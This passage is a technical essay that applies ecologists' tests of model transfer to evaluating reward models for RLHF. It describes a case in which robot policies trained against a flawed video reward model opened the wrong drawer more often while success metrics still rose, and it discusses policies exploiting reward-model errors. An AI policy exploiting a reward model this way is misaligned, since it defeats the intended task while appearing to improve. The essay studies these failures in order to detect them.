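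Blocked cross-validation leaves out whole groups of cases, such as a region, a period or a range of environments. Wenger and Olden (2012), in *Assessing transferability of ecological models*, used it to test how well models of brook trout and brown trout transfer within the western United States. They tested each type of model on randomly chosen records, and then on whole bands of the map left out of the fitting. According to Methods Blog's *Why Simpler Models are Better* (2012), random forests, which average many decision trees, did best on the random records, followed by neural networks and then by regressions limited to straight lines and quadratic curves. The regressions did best on the bands, so someone who used the random test to choose a model for a new area would have picked the wrong one.

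Wenger and Olden (2013) described five models of brook trout in a later talk, *Simpler Species Distribution Models Yield Better Predictions*. The simplest model transferred best to new places, although it performed worst on the data used to fit the models. The species and part of the country are the same as in the earlier work, so the talk adds little independent evidence.

Charney, Record and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space*, using 286,551 forest plots in the western United States, 108 tree species and 11 algorithms, one of which combined the predictions of the others. For each species, they divided the map into quadrants at the median latitude and longitude of its records. They then fitted each algorithm in one quadrant and predicted the species' presence in the diagonally opposite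 one, with up to 432 transfers per algorithm.

The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen plot with the species scores higher than a randomly chosen plot without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a held-out 30 percent of the plots in the training quadrant, the average AUC was above 0.7 for every algorithm. In the opposite quadrant, the median was near 0.7 for most algorithms, but the results varied much more. For many common algorithms, about 30 percent of the transfers did worse than chance. The share of transfers that beat chance ranged from 79 percent for generalized linear models, a family of simple regressions, to 46 percent for a method that only records the range of climates where a species occurs.

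The models typically overpredicted, often expecting species with narrow ranges to grow on most plots in the new quadrant. Random forests again ranked much better within the training quadrant than outside it. Charney and colleagues point out that for about one species in three, a manager who used such a map to draw a reserve could do worse than by drawing one at random.

Models that predict bird counts lose accuracy in the same way. Ecologists divided the ranges of 129 North American bird species into hexagons of about 106,000 square kilometers and fitted a random forest to the bird counts in each. They tested each model on 130-kilometer blocks held out from its own hexagon and on every other hexagon in the species' range. For the 109 species whose models worked at least modestly well in their own hexagons, the correlation between predicted and actual counts was on average 43 percent lower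 in other hexagons. Among the 96 species with enough data to compare causes, unfamiliar climate or vegetation helped explain the loss for 54 percent, and geographic distance for 28 percent.

The comparison within hexagons was a blocked test, but it still overestimated transfer to other hexagons. Blocking helps only if the blocks left out are about as different from the training data as the cases in which people will use the model.

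### When blocking is too pessimistic

Held-out blocks can also differ too much from the training data. Charney and colleagues call their own test stringent and suggest that models might have done better with three quadrants for training and one for testing. A species' records in one quadrant may cover only part of the climates it tolerates. If they cover only the cool half of its range, a model trained on them can learn that the species becomes more common as temperature rises, but not that it becomes rarer again in hotter places. A model fitted to all the data would not have this problem.

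Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) make a more general objection in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. Many maps cover the same area that the surveyors sampled, so most places on the map are close to a sampled plot. Leaving out whole regions therefore tests harder predictions than the map makes. In their experiment with maps of forest biomass, random cross-validation was less biased than spatial blocking. Random cross-validation did badly when the plots were strongly clustered, but blocking did worse. They recommend drawing a new random sample from the mapped area, which gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy without assuming anything about how similar neighboring places are.

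Such a sample is expensive to collect in a remote region and impossible to collect for a future climate. Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) offer a compromise called nearest-neighbor distance matching. They measure the distance from each place where they need a prediction to the nearest training record. They then hold out one record at a time and drop some of its neighbors from the training data, until the distances from test records to their nearest training records have the same distribution as the distances they measured. The method drops few neighbors if the map only fills gaps between plots, so the test resembles ordinary cross-validation, but it leaves out large areas if the map covers a distant region.

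Matching distances settles only part of the disagreement, because it works only when the data contain records far enough apart, and it assumes that error depends on distance in the same way inside and outside the surveyed area. A test built from the old region's records also cannot reveal non-stationarity in the new one. Still, the dispute is mostly about the purpose of the prediction. Wadoux and colleagues consider maps of the sampled area, while the tests on trout, trees and birds concern transfer to places the training data left out.

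A developer can follow the advice of Wadoux and colleagues by testing the reward model on a random sample of the current policy's answers. With 400 judged pairs and an accuracy of 75 percent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. But this sample represents only the current policy. To test how well the model will do a thousand training steps later, the developer has to use answers that are less familiar to the reward model.

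### Held-out policies, checkpoints and top-scored answers

A developer can split preference data by the policy that generated the answers. With five policies, the developer trains the reward model on data from four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this for each policy. All answers to a given prompt should also stay on the same side of the split, so that the reward model isn't trained on the test prompts. A held-out policy is a hard test only if its answers differ from those of the other policies. If all five were versions of one chatbot with the same style, holding one out would be close to splitting the data at random.

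Blocking by time is closer to what happens in training. Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. They can train a reward model on judgments of answers from early checkpoints and test it on answers from later ones. Suppose its accuracy is 75 percent on answers from step 500, 71 percent at step 1,000 and 64 percent at step 1,500. A random split of the pooled answers would hide this decline, because the reward model would have trained on answers from all three checkpoints.

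The later checkpoints should come from training against the reward model being tested, or a very similar one. A policy trained against a different reward model learns to exploit that model's errors, so its answers may not expose the errors in the one being tested.

If training a policy is too expensive, a developer can instead use best-of-n sampling with a large n as the held-out behavior. Scoring answers is much cheaper than having people judge them, so the developer can score many answers and pay for judgments only on high-scoring ones. For example, suppose the policy writes 64 answers to each of 500 new prompts, and annotators compare the highest-scoring of all 64 with the highest-scoring of eight chosen at random from them. These are the same answer for about one prompt in eight, which leaves about 440 comparisons and a standard error of 2.4 percentage points in the preference rate. If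 annotators prefer the best-of-64 answer only 45 percent of the time, quality has probably started to fall somewhere between 8 and 64 draws, regardless of the reward model's accuracy on random pairs.

This test covers only mild optimization. Best-of-64 corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 3.2, and reinforcement learning often exceeds that. Like any blocked test, this one supports predictions about answers roughly as unfamiliar as those in the held-out block.

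### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

A developer can look up an existing reward model's score on a benchmark, a fixed public test. Several groups have checked how well these scores predict results in practice, and found that it depends on how the reward model is used.

A reward model's benchmark score predicts its best-of-n performance well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts covering factuality, mathematics, safety and three other areas. In most areas, the reward model has to rate the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25 percent. About 70 percent of the prompts were unpublished requests from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests.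 The correlation between benchmark score and average performance on those tests was 0.87.

Benchmark scores were much weaker predictors of how well trained policies performed. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. Low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. This may be good news, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. But it also means a developer gains little by choosing the higher-scoring of two decent reward models.

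Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different versions of a language model, and also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks and conclude that high accuracy is necessary but "not sufficient". They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and prompts, instead of using the finished reward model.

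The mismatch in prompts is a clear case of transfer to unfamiliar inputs. The effect of lineage is harder to explain, because the benchmark's answers came from 20 different models and the high-scoring reward models judged those well. Malik and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint of each run, so their comparison leaves out any decline after the peak, which is where reward models of similar accuracy might differ most.

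In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies. They used nine reward models that had scored well on the original RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Each model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and they used its choices to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favor the chosen answer in each pair. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies.

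The best of the nine policies scored 1216 on the site's scale and the worst scored 1172. The Llama model they all started from scored 1178, and four of the nine policies did no better than that. The worst policy was trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

Of the measures that Frick and colleagues compared, pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories, such as hard prompts or mathematics, predicted them slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall predicted almost nothing, possibly because ranking chatbots averages over many answers and hides the errors on single answers that affect training.

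Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. This doesn't make a low score a good sign, because all nine reward models scored high and the small differences between them may reflect how closely each developer had tuned to the benchmark. The positive correlations are uncertain too. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it was the highest of many that Frick and colleagues computed. The test also used DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers from the starting policy, so the reward models never had to score the unfamiliar answers that arise during PPO.

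Benchmarks for personal preferences, where different users want different answers, do even worse. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three of them by how well their rankings of reward models matched the rankings after best-of-n and after PPO. The best one reached rank correlations of only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, and the other two stayed below 0.15.

### Testing by training a policy

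The most direct test is to train a policy on the reward model and look at what it does. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) argued in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that even this can mislead if the policy and the reward model learned together, because people keep judging the policy's latest behavior and the reward model has to be right only about the behavior that policy tries. They instead froze the finished reward model and trained a new policy from scratch. In small grid-like environments and simulated robot control, some reward models that had worked with their original policy failed to train a new one. How badly they failed depended on the design of the reward model and on which behavior its training data included. This test is a form of blocking, since the new policy passes through behavior that the old one had left behind or never tried.

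Luo and colleagues found a failure that can survive retraining as well. They studied reward models that use video to assess whether a robot has carried out an instruction. Developers commonly check whether such a reward model separates successes from failures and whether the policy succeeds more often after training. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. When Luo and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model called Robometer, both checks passed, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often.

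| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's record of whether the task was done | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The simulator's record counts as the true reward, so the last row shows that the policy could improve without opening the wrong drawer more often. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 percent of trials to 24.2 percent with policies trained against Robometer, and to 10.0 percent with policies trained on the true reward.

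The first check passed because most failures were easy to recognize. Robometer's AUC for successes against all failures was 0.850, but against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, little better than chance. The overall figure is a weighted average,

AUC(all failures) = λ · AUC(wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) · AUC(other failures),

where λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. Here λ is about 0.17. In most of the other failures the robot accomplished little, and Robometer told them from successes with an AUC above 0.9, which pulled up the average. Ecologists know a version of this problem. As Charney and colleagues note, a model's AUC depends on how large an area the test covers. Adding a distant desert to a test of a forest tree adds many absences that any model gets right.

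The second check passed because wrong-drawer failures mostly replaced other failures, not successes. Luo and colleagues explain this with the closed-form optimum under a KL penalty. If p(c) is the share of attempts with outcome c, then for large β

d ln p(c) / d(1/β) = (average score of outcome c) − (average score of all attempts).

An outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the overall average, even if successes score higher. Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts, so both outcomes became more common, while attempts in which the robot accomplished little became less common.

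These averages can be computed from the starting policy's behavior alone, so the rule can give a warning before any training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead of the red cube. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for those two outcomes. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would become more common in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised them from 20 percent of attempts to 69 percent in that arrangement and reduced them from 18 percent to zero in the other two.

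The rule gave the right direction in all nine main studies. Seven of these predictions were made before training, and the other two, for the drawer experiments with Robometer, were made when the results were already known. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. In a further set of drawer experiments with Robometer, the change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the average score of those failures and the overall average, but only 0.10 with the AUC for successes against wrong-drawer failures.

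The check also showed when a repair had worked. Luo and colleagues redrew each video to put the objects that the instruction didn't mention back in their original places, then rescored it with Robometer. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Training on the new scores raised successes by 14.1 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

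The evidence comes from two robot tasks, but the rule follows from the same formula that describes training on text with a KL penalty. To apply it to a chatbot, a developer would sample answers from the starting policy, have people mark the ones with a known fault, such as invented sources, and compare the average score of the marked answers with the average for all answers. The developer has to make this comparison separately for each prompt, because a reward model's scores have no common zero point across prompts.

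The rule is exact only for light optimization. With heavier optimization, the outcome's share of the highest scores matters more than its average score, and training can produce behavior that the starting policy never showed. The check also requires someone to name the fault in advance, and it can't score a fault that is absent from the sample.

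## How ecologists measure distance from training data

A held-out test measures a reward model's error on answers about as unfamiliar as those in the held-out block. To apply that result to a new policy, a developer also needs to know how unfamiliar the new policy's answers are. Ecologists have several measures of unfamiliarity for species distribution models, all of which compare the features of a new case with those of a reference set, usually the training cases. None requires the right answer for the new case, so they can provide a warning before anyone collects new judgments or observations.

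A case can be new in two ways. In range novelty, at least one feature lies outside the range seen in the reference set. In combination novelty, every feature lies within its range, but the features occur together in an unfamiliar way.

A small made-up example is enough to compare the measures. Suppose annotators judged five answers, and we describe each one by its length in hundreds of words and its number of hedges, phrases such as "this may not apply to you". The training answers are (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4). Longer answers usually contain more hedges, and the correlation is 0.8. The policy then writes two new answers:

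- A = (4, 2) has 400 words and two hedges. Both numbers are ordinary, but the training answer of that length has five hedges.
- B = (7, 6) is longer than any training answer and has more hedges, but it continues the pattern of longer answers having more hedges.

A has combination novelty and B has range novelty. Which one is riskier to score depends on the measure.

### Checking ranges and combinations

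The multivariate environmental similarity surface, or MESS, compares a new case with the reference set one feature at a time. Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010) introduced it in *The art of modelling range-shifting species* and built it into MaxEnt, a widely used program for species distribution models. For each feature, let f be the share of training values that are no larger than the new value. The similarity is then as follows, in the version coded in *Calculate Multivariate Environmental Similarity*, a function for the statistics language R:

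| Share f | Similarity for this feature |
|---|---|
| f = 0 | 100 · (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) |
| 0 < f ≤ 0.5 | 200f |
| 0.5 < f < 1 | 200(1 − f) |
| f = 1 | 100 · (maximum − value) / (maximum − minimum) |

The minimum and maximum come from the reference set. A value near the median gets a similarity close to 100, and a value outside the range gets a negative similarity. MESS is the lowest similarity among the features.

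Four of the five training answers are no longer than A, so f is 0.8 for length and the similarity is 40. Two of the five have no more hedges than A, so f is 0.4 and the similarity is 80. The MESS of A is the lower of these, 40, which makes A fairly ordinary by this measure. B exceeds the greatest training length by 2, which is half the range of 4, so its similarity for length is −50. Its similarity for hedges is −25, so its MESS is −50, which makes it clearly new.

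MESS is easy to calculate and explain, and it identifies the feature responsible for a low score. Elith and colleagues used it on the cane toad, an invasive species still spreading across Australia. They had records of 1,183 places with toads and 451 without, each described by eight climate variables. An earlier model built on nearly the same records had predicted suitable habitat along the southern coast. The MESS maps showed that these records covered so few climates that a model would have to extrapolate even to predict where toads could live today. Elith and colleagues use such maps mainly to find where predictions need a closer look, though they also suggest hiding the predictions there.

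MESS cannot detect combination novelty, because it scores each feature separately. Elith and colleagues point this out and recommend separate checks for changed correlations. The overall MESS score is also just the score of the worst feature, so an answer slightly out of range on one feature can get the same score as an answer slightly out of range on ten.

Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) addressed both problems in *Here be dragons*, which introduced extrapolation detection, or ExDet. Its range part adds up the violations instead of keeping the largest:

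range part = sum over features of min(0, (value − minimum)/range, (maximum − value)/range)

For B this is −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75. For A it is zero, so ExDet goes on to the combination part, which uses the Mahalanobis distance D. This distance takes account of how spread out and how correlated the features are in the reference set. For a new case p, a reference set with mean c, and the matrix M of the features' variances and covariances,

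D² = (p − c)ᵀ M⁻¹ (p − c)

combination part = D² of the new case / largest D² in the reference set

In the example, both features have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 2. The training answer in the middle, (3, 3), has a D² of 0, and the other four have a D² of 2. A has a D² of 4, twice the highest training value, so its combination part is 2. According to the documentation for *r.exdet*, a version of ExDet for the free mapping program GRASS, any value above 1 indicates a novel combination. ExDet therefore flags A, although MESS did not.

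ExDet's two parts have different scales, so comparing −0.75 with 2 doesn't show which answer is more unusual. ExDet also uses only the range part when a case is out of range. For example, a third answer at (7, 1) has 700 words and one hedge. Its length is as far out of range as B's, and it breaks the pattern much more sharply than A does. But its hedge count is within range, so its ExDet value is only −0.5, which is less extreme than B's.

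Both measures can fail to detect a gap in the middle of the training data. Suppose half the training answers have 100 words and half have 1,000. An answer with 550 words gets the maximum score of 100 from MESS because it lies at the median, and a combination part of 0 from ExDet because it lies at the mean. But the closest answers the annotators judged are 450 words shorter or longer.

### Measuring the distance to the nearest training cases

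The remedy for gaps is to measure how far a new case is from actual training cases instead of from their range or center. Mobility-oriented parity, or MOP, takes the average distance from the new case to the nearest few training cases, for example the nearest 5 percent. It then converts this average to a similarity between 0 and 1:

MOP = 1 − (average distance for this case) / (largest average distance among the new cases)

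MOP averages over several neighbors, so a single odd training case affects it less than it affects a nearest-neighbor distance. But any case that is out of range in at least one feature gets a MOP of 0, however far out it is. The scaling is also a problem because it makes the result depend on which other new cases are in the batch. Adding one very strange answer makes the others look more familiar, although neither they nor the training data have changed. In the example, B is out of range and always gets a MOP of 0, while A's value depends on the rest of the batch.

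Shape, a measure from 2023, uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest single training case. It divides this by the average Mahalanobis distance of the training cases from their center:

Shape = (smallest D between the new case and a training case) / (average D between a training case and the center)

The denominator in the example is 1.13. The nearest training answers to A are (5, 4) and (2, 1), both at a distance of 1.41, which gives A a Shape value of 1.25. The nearest one to B is (5, 4), at a distance of 1.33, which gives B a value of 1.18. A is therefore slightly more novel than B by this measure. The long answer with one hedge has a Shape value of 4.4, although ExDet scored it as less novel than B. Shape also detects the gap between short and long answers, since the 550-word answer, which falls in that gap, has a value of about 1.

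Shape has no built-in limit, so the user decides how much novelty is too much. Its developers see this as an advantage because different species needed different limits in their tests, but they acknowledge that the choice is subjective. Shape also weights all features equally, even those the model doesn't use.

The dissimilarity index of Meyer and Pebesma (2020), from *Predicting into unknown space*, weights features by how much the model uses them. The calculation has four steps:

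1. Subtract each feature's training mean and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each feature by its importance in the fitted model, for instance by how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles that feature's values.
3. Find the ordinary straight-line distance from the new case to the nearest training case.
4. Divide it by the average distance between all pairs of training cases.

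An index of 0 means the new case is identical to a training case in every feature the model uses. An index above 1 means the new case is further from its nearest training case than training cases are from each other on average.

With equal weights, A has an index of 0.48 and B has an index of 0.97. If the reward model uses only length, A's index drops to 0, because one of the training answers also has 400 words. B's index rises slightly, to 1. The drop for A makes sense, because an unusual number of hedges cannot cause errors in a model that ignores hedges. The same answer can therefore be close to the training data for one reward model and far from it for another with the same training data.

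The index also depends on the scale used to measure each feature. Meyer and Pebesma note that replacing a feature with its logarithm would not affect a random forest's predictions but would strongly affect the distances. MESS has a similar weakness outside the training range. With length on a logarithmic scale, B falls outside the training range by 21 percent of that range instead of 50 percent. Within the range, MESS uses only the order of the values, so A's score stays at 40.

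### Why the measures disagree

The results for the two answers are as follows.

| Measure | Compares a new case with | A = (4, 2) | B = (7, 6) | More novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESS | Range and ranks of each feature | 40 | −50 | B |
| ExDet | Range, then center and correlation | 2 (combination) | −0.75 (range) | No common scale |
| Shape | Nearest training case, allowing for correlation | 1.25 | 1.18 | A, narrowly |
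| Dissimilarity index, equal weights | Nearest training case, ignoring correlation | 0.48 | 0.97 | B |

Shape and the dissimilarity index both measure distance to the nearest training case, but they rank the two answers in opposite order because only Shape accounts for the correlation between length and hedging. The training answers are spread along a diagonal from short, plain answers to long, hedged ones, with a standard deviation of 2.12 along the diagonal and 0.71 across it. The Mahalanobis distance used by Shape therefore counts a step across the diagonal three times as heavily as a step along it. B is two diagonal units from (5, 4) in the direction where the data vary most, while A is off to the side, so Shape ranks A as further away. The dissimilarity index counts both directions equally, so it ranks B as further away.

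The better ordering depends on what the reward model might have gotten wrong. Suppose one reward model's score for each answer equals the answer's length, and another's equals its number of hedges. On the five training answers, the two scores never differ by more than 1 point, so it is hard to tell from those answers which model is right. The scores differ by 1 point on B and by 2 on A. If the danger is that the reward model rewards the wrong one of two correlated features, A is the riskier answer, and the right measure is one that allows for correlation.

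Now suppose that annotators prefer longer answers up to about 500 words and shorter ones beyond that. A reward model that learned "longer is better" from the training answers judges A's length correctly but overrates B, because the training data didn't show where the preference reverses. Range novelty is then the greater danger, and MESS and the dissimilarity index give the more useful warning.

A developer can't tell from the features alone which of these errors the model has made. A developer who uses only one measure therefore assumes something about how the model is likely to fail, so it seems wiser to calculate at least one measure of each kind.

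### The area of applicability

Using a distance to make decisions requires a threshold between familiar and unfamiliar cases. MESS uses the edge of the training range. Meyer and Pebesma derive their threshold from cross-validation. For each training case, they calculate the dissimilarity index to the nearest training case in a different fold. These values measure how unfamiliar the test cases were during cross-validation. The area of applicability contains all new cases whose index is no higher than a threshold taken from these values, and the cross-validated error should hold there on average.

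If we leave out one training answer at a time, four of the five answers have an index of 0.48, and the middle one, (3, 3), has an index of 0.77. The original method puts the threshold at the 95th percentile, which is about 0.71 here, so A is inside the area and B is outside. In the published version, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) replaced the percentile with the largest value left after removing outliers. That rule discards 0.77 and puts the threshold at 0.48, with A exactly on the boundary. Five answers are too few for either rule, but the example shows how much the threshold can depend on one training case when the data are sparse.

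The threshold also depends on how the folds are chosen. With clustered data and random folds, most test cases have a close neighbor in another fold, so the low cross-validated error applies only to a small area around the clusters. Leaving out whole clusters gives a larger error that applies to a larger area. Meyer and Pebesma tried both on a simulated map of Europe with 500 training points in 50 clusters. Random folds gave a cross-validated error of 0.021, and the true error in the area it applied to was 0.024. Leaving out clusters gave 0.039, and the true error in that larger area was 0.043.

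Both pairs of numbers are correct, but it would be a mistake to combine the error from the random folds with the area from the clustered ones. A developer who splits judgments at random and reports 75 percent accuracy has measured accuracy on answers that closely resemble the training answers, so the area of applicability would be small.

A sharp boundary is convenient but crude, because a user who needs high accuracy should stop trusting predictions at a smaller distance than one who needs only a rough guide. The 2021 version therefore also fits a curve that relates the dissimilarity index to the cross-validated error. Meyer and Pebesma group the training cases into clusters by their features and test the model on whole clusters left out of training. They repeat this with fewer, larger clusters so that each round tests the model on less familiar cases. The curve extends only as far as the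 training cases differ from one another, and an error estimate beyond that point would itself be an extrapolation.

A prediction inside the area of applicability should be about as good as the cross-validation suggested, even if that is poor. In a tutorial called *Area of applicability of spatial prediction models*, Meyer (2026) fits a model of soil moisture to data from 42 sensors on a farm. The cross-validated model explains only about 2 percent of the variation. The software still draws an area of applicability for it, but users can expect the predictions inside that area to be nearly useless.

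### Counting the neighbors

A new case near a single stray training case can have the same nearest-neighbor distance as one in the middle of a dense cluster, even though the model has much more evidence in the cluster. If the stray case is mislabeled, a flexible model may predict the same wrong label for everything around it.

In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) refine the area of applicability by counting the training cases within the threshold distance of a new case. A new case outside the area has a count of zero. In the example, A has a count of 1 and B has a count of 0 under either version of the threshold, so A is inside the area but has the least support possible there.

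To test the count, they simulated a response to Europe's climate, trained a random forest on 100 points, and compared its predictions with the true values across the continent. They did this once with randomly scattered points and once with points in ten clusters. Each time, they used cross-validation to fit one curve relating error to the dissimilarity index and another relating error to the count, then checked both curves against the true errors inside the area of applicability.

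| Training points | Variation in true error explained by the index | Variation in true error explained by the count |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 57% | 74% |
| In ten clusters | 40% | 71% |

The count predicted the error better in both cases, especially when the data were clustered, as preference data often are. But the test used one simulated response and one set of points for each design, and the count badly overestimated the error in some places.

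Schumacher and colleagues then used 703 surveyed plots to map the number of plant species across South America. Parts of the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but also a low count, meaning that each place there resembled at least one plot, but only a few. Those parts would have seemed well covered from the index alone. Nobody can check how large the errors there are without a complete survey of the continent's plants.

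*dsmextra*, an earlier software package for wildlife surveys, already reports ExDet together with the percentage of the training data that lies near each new case. A percentage is easier to compare between data sets than a count of neighbors, since doubling the amount of similar data roughly doubles the count. The advantage of the count is that its radius comes from the model's own test, but it is slow to calculate for large data sets because it requires the distance from every new case to every training case.

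### Whether novelty predicts error

These measures are useful only if errors are larger for cases far from the training data. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, because checking a whole map requires knowing the true value at every location.

Meyer and Pebesma ran 972 simulations. They invented 81 response variables that depended on the European climate, sampled each one at 25, 50, 75 or 100 random places, and repeated the sampling three times. For every sample, they trained a random forest on 19 climate variables, only some of which affected the response. They tried six thresholds for the dissimilarity index, from the 25th percentile of the cross-validated training values to the maximum, and compared the true error inside the area each threshold defined with the cross-validated error. At the 95th percentile, the average difference was 0.002. Outside the area, the true error was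 considerably higher than the cross-validated error.

Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile because it made the errors match, so the close match inside the area is weaker evidence than it looks. The difference in error between inside and outside is more informative. In one simulation, with a response between 0 and 1, the cross-validated error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. Across the map, the index correlated with the size of the error at 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. Disagreement among the forest's 500 trees, a common measure of a model's uncertainty, did not match the pattern of errors.

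The cross-validated error does not always match the true error so closely. In Meyer's tutorial, which uses a different simulated response and 75 clustered points, the cross-validated error with random folds was 921, but the true error inside the area was 1,365. With whole clusters left out, the figures were 2,495 and 3,309. The true error was a third to a half larger than the cross-validated error. Meyer describes this as high agreement, which seems generous, though the errors outside the two areas were about three times as large as those inside.

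The developers of Shape carried out the broadest comparison of the measures. They used 760 virtual species, for which the computer defines exactly which climates are suitable. The species varied in how wide a range of climates they tolerated and whether they had spread to all the suitable places, and the models learned from either 100 or 20 records. The developers fitted six algorithms to each species, for a total of 4,560 models, and projected them onto the whole world. They then set the predicted suitability to zero wherever a measure flagged the climate as too novel.

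This roughly halved the average error, from 0.248 to 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every measure helped. MESS, ExDet, MOP and a simpler check for unseen combinations gave similar improvements, while the area of applicability did as well or somewhat worse. Shape most often had the lowest error, but its developers tried a range of limits for it and only the standard limit for most of the others, so it had more chances to score well. Strict limits worked best for species with narrow tolerances and looser ones for species with broad tolerances, so a user who didn't know a species' tolerance in advance could not be sure of picking the best limit.

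Much of the improvement probably came from using zero as the replacement. A species with limited climatic tolerance cannot live in most of the world, so "unsuitable" is a good guess for a climate unlike any in its records. The models tended to predict too much habitat in such places, so almost any measure that removed those predictions would have helped. A reward model has no equally safe default. If a developer gives every unfamiliar answer the lowest score, the policy will learn to avoid new kinds of answers, including good ones.

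Qiao, Feng and colleagues (2019) separated the two kinds of novelty in *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models*, the test of 11 algorithms mentioned earlier. They created 16 virtual species in Eurasia and divided each one's potential range into six regions. They fitted each algorithm to one region, tested it on the other five, and sorted the test places into three groups:

- familiar climates, inside a surface wrapped tightly around the training cases in a space of three climate variables
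- novel combinations, outside that surface but within the range of each variable
- novel ranges, with at least one variable outside its training range

The main score was the sum of the shares of suitable and unsuitable places that a model identified correctly, minus one, so zero is no better than chance. All 11 algorithms did well in familiar climates and worse as novelty increased, but the size of the loss varied greatly. In novel ranges, six algorithms scored close to zero, while the other five still did better than chance. The same amount of novelty can therefore do little harm to one model and make another useless, depending on what each model predicts outside its training range. A measure based only on the features cannot show this difference.

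Qiao and colleagues also question whether it makes sense to grade novelty. They argue that extrapolation means predicting outside the data, so a case barely outside is as much an extrapolation as one far outside. Shape, by contrast, measures novelty by degree. Both definitions are reasonable, but a developer who has to choose between two unfamiliar answers needs a graded measure, and simulations suggest that error tends to grow with distance from the data.

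Chen, Liang and Feng measured this growth directly in *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*. They trained models on 1,000 simulated cases with three features and a known formula for the response. They then changed the test data by shifting one feature by up to six times its training range and by setting the correlation between two features to values between −0.9 and 0.9. They also used different formulas, different correlations in the training data and two kinds of model. This gave 2,394 set-ups, and they ran each one 1,000 times.

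Errors doubled when the shift reached about 0.4 of the feature's range, or when the correlation changed by more than 0.9. Both changes are large. The range of 1,000 normally distributed values is typically about 6.5 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.4 moves the average case by 2.6 standard deviations and puts about a quarter of the cases outside the training range. A correlation that changes by 0.9 might go from strongly positive to slightly negative. Over the full span of the simulations, range novelty increased errors more than changed correlations did. A changed correlation also made less difference once a feature had moved far from its training values.

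When the features were strongly correlated in the training data, a later change in correlation did more harm, especially to models with more terms. Answer A is an example. If length and hedging go together in the training data, the data contain little evidence about their separate effects, and the reward model's errors appear when a policy writes long answers without hedges.

A linear regression was less affected by both kinds of change than a random forest. With moderate correlations in training, the regression's errors stayed below twice their normal size up to a shift of 0.6, while the random forest's errors doubled at about 0.3. But Chen and colleagues gave the regression the exact form of the true relation, which nobody knows for a real species or for human preferences. The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9 also depend on the formulas and noise they used, so applying them to reward models would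 be a guess.

Real data also support the pattern, but less strongly than simulations do. In the North American bird models described earlier, unfamiliar climate or vegetation helped explain the loss of accuracy for only about half of the species with enough data. Simulations give clearer results partly because the simulated response is an exact or nearly exact function of the features. Meyer and Pebesma, like Schumacher and colleagues, expect a weaker link between novelty and error when the features predict the response poorly, because most of the error then has another cause.

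Novelty can also cause no error. If annotators do prefer longer answers up to 700 words, a reward model that extends the trend to B will be right, even though the training data gave no grounds for confidence. A high novelty score means the error is unknown, and unknown errors are larger on average.

### Changes that leave the features alone

A distance measure that uses only features cannot detect a change in how those features relate to the right answer, as the earlier example with headings showed. It also cannot detect changes in relevant variables that nobody recorded.

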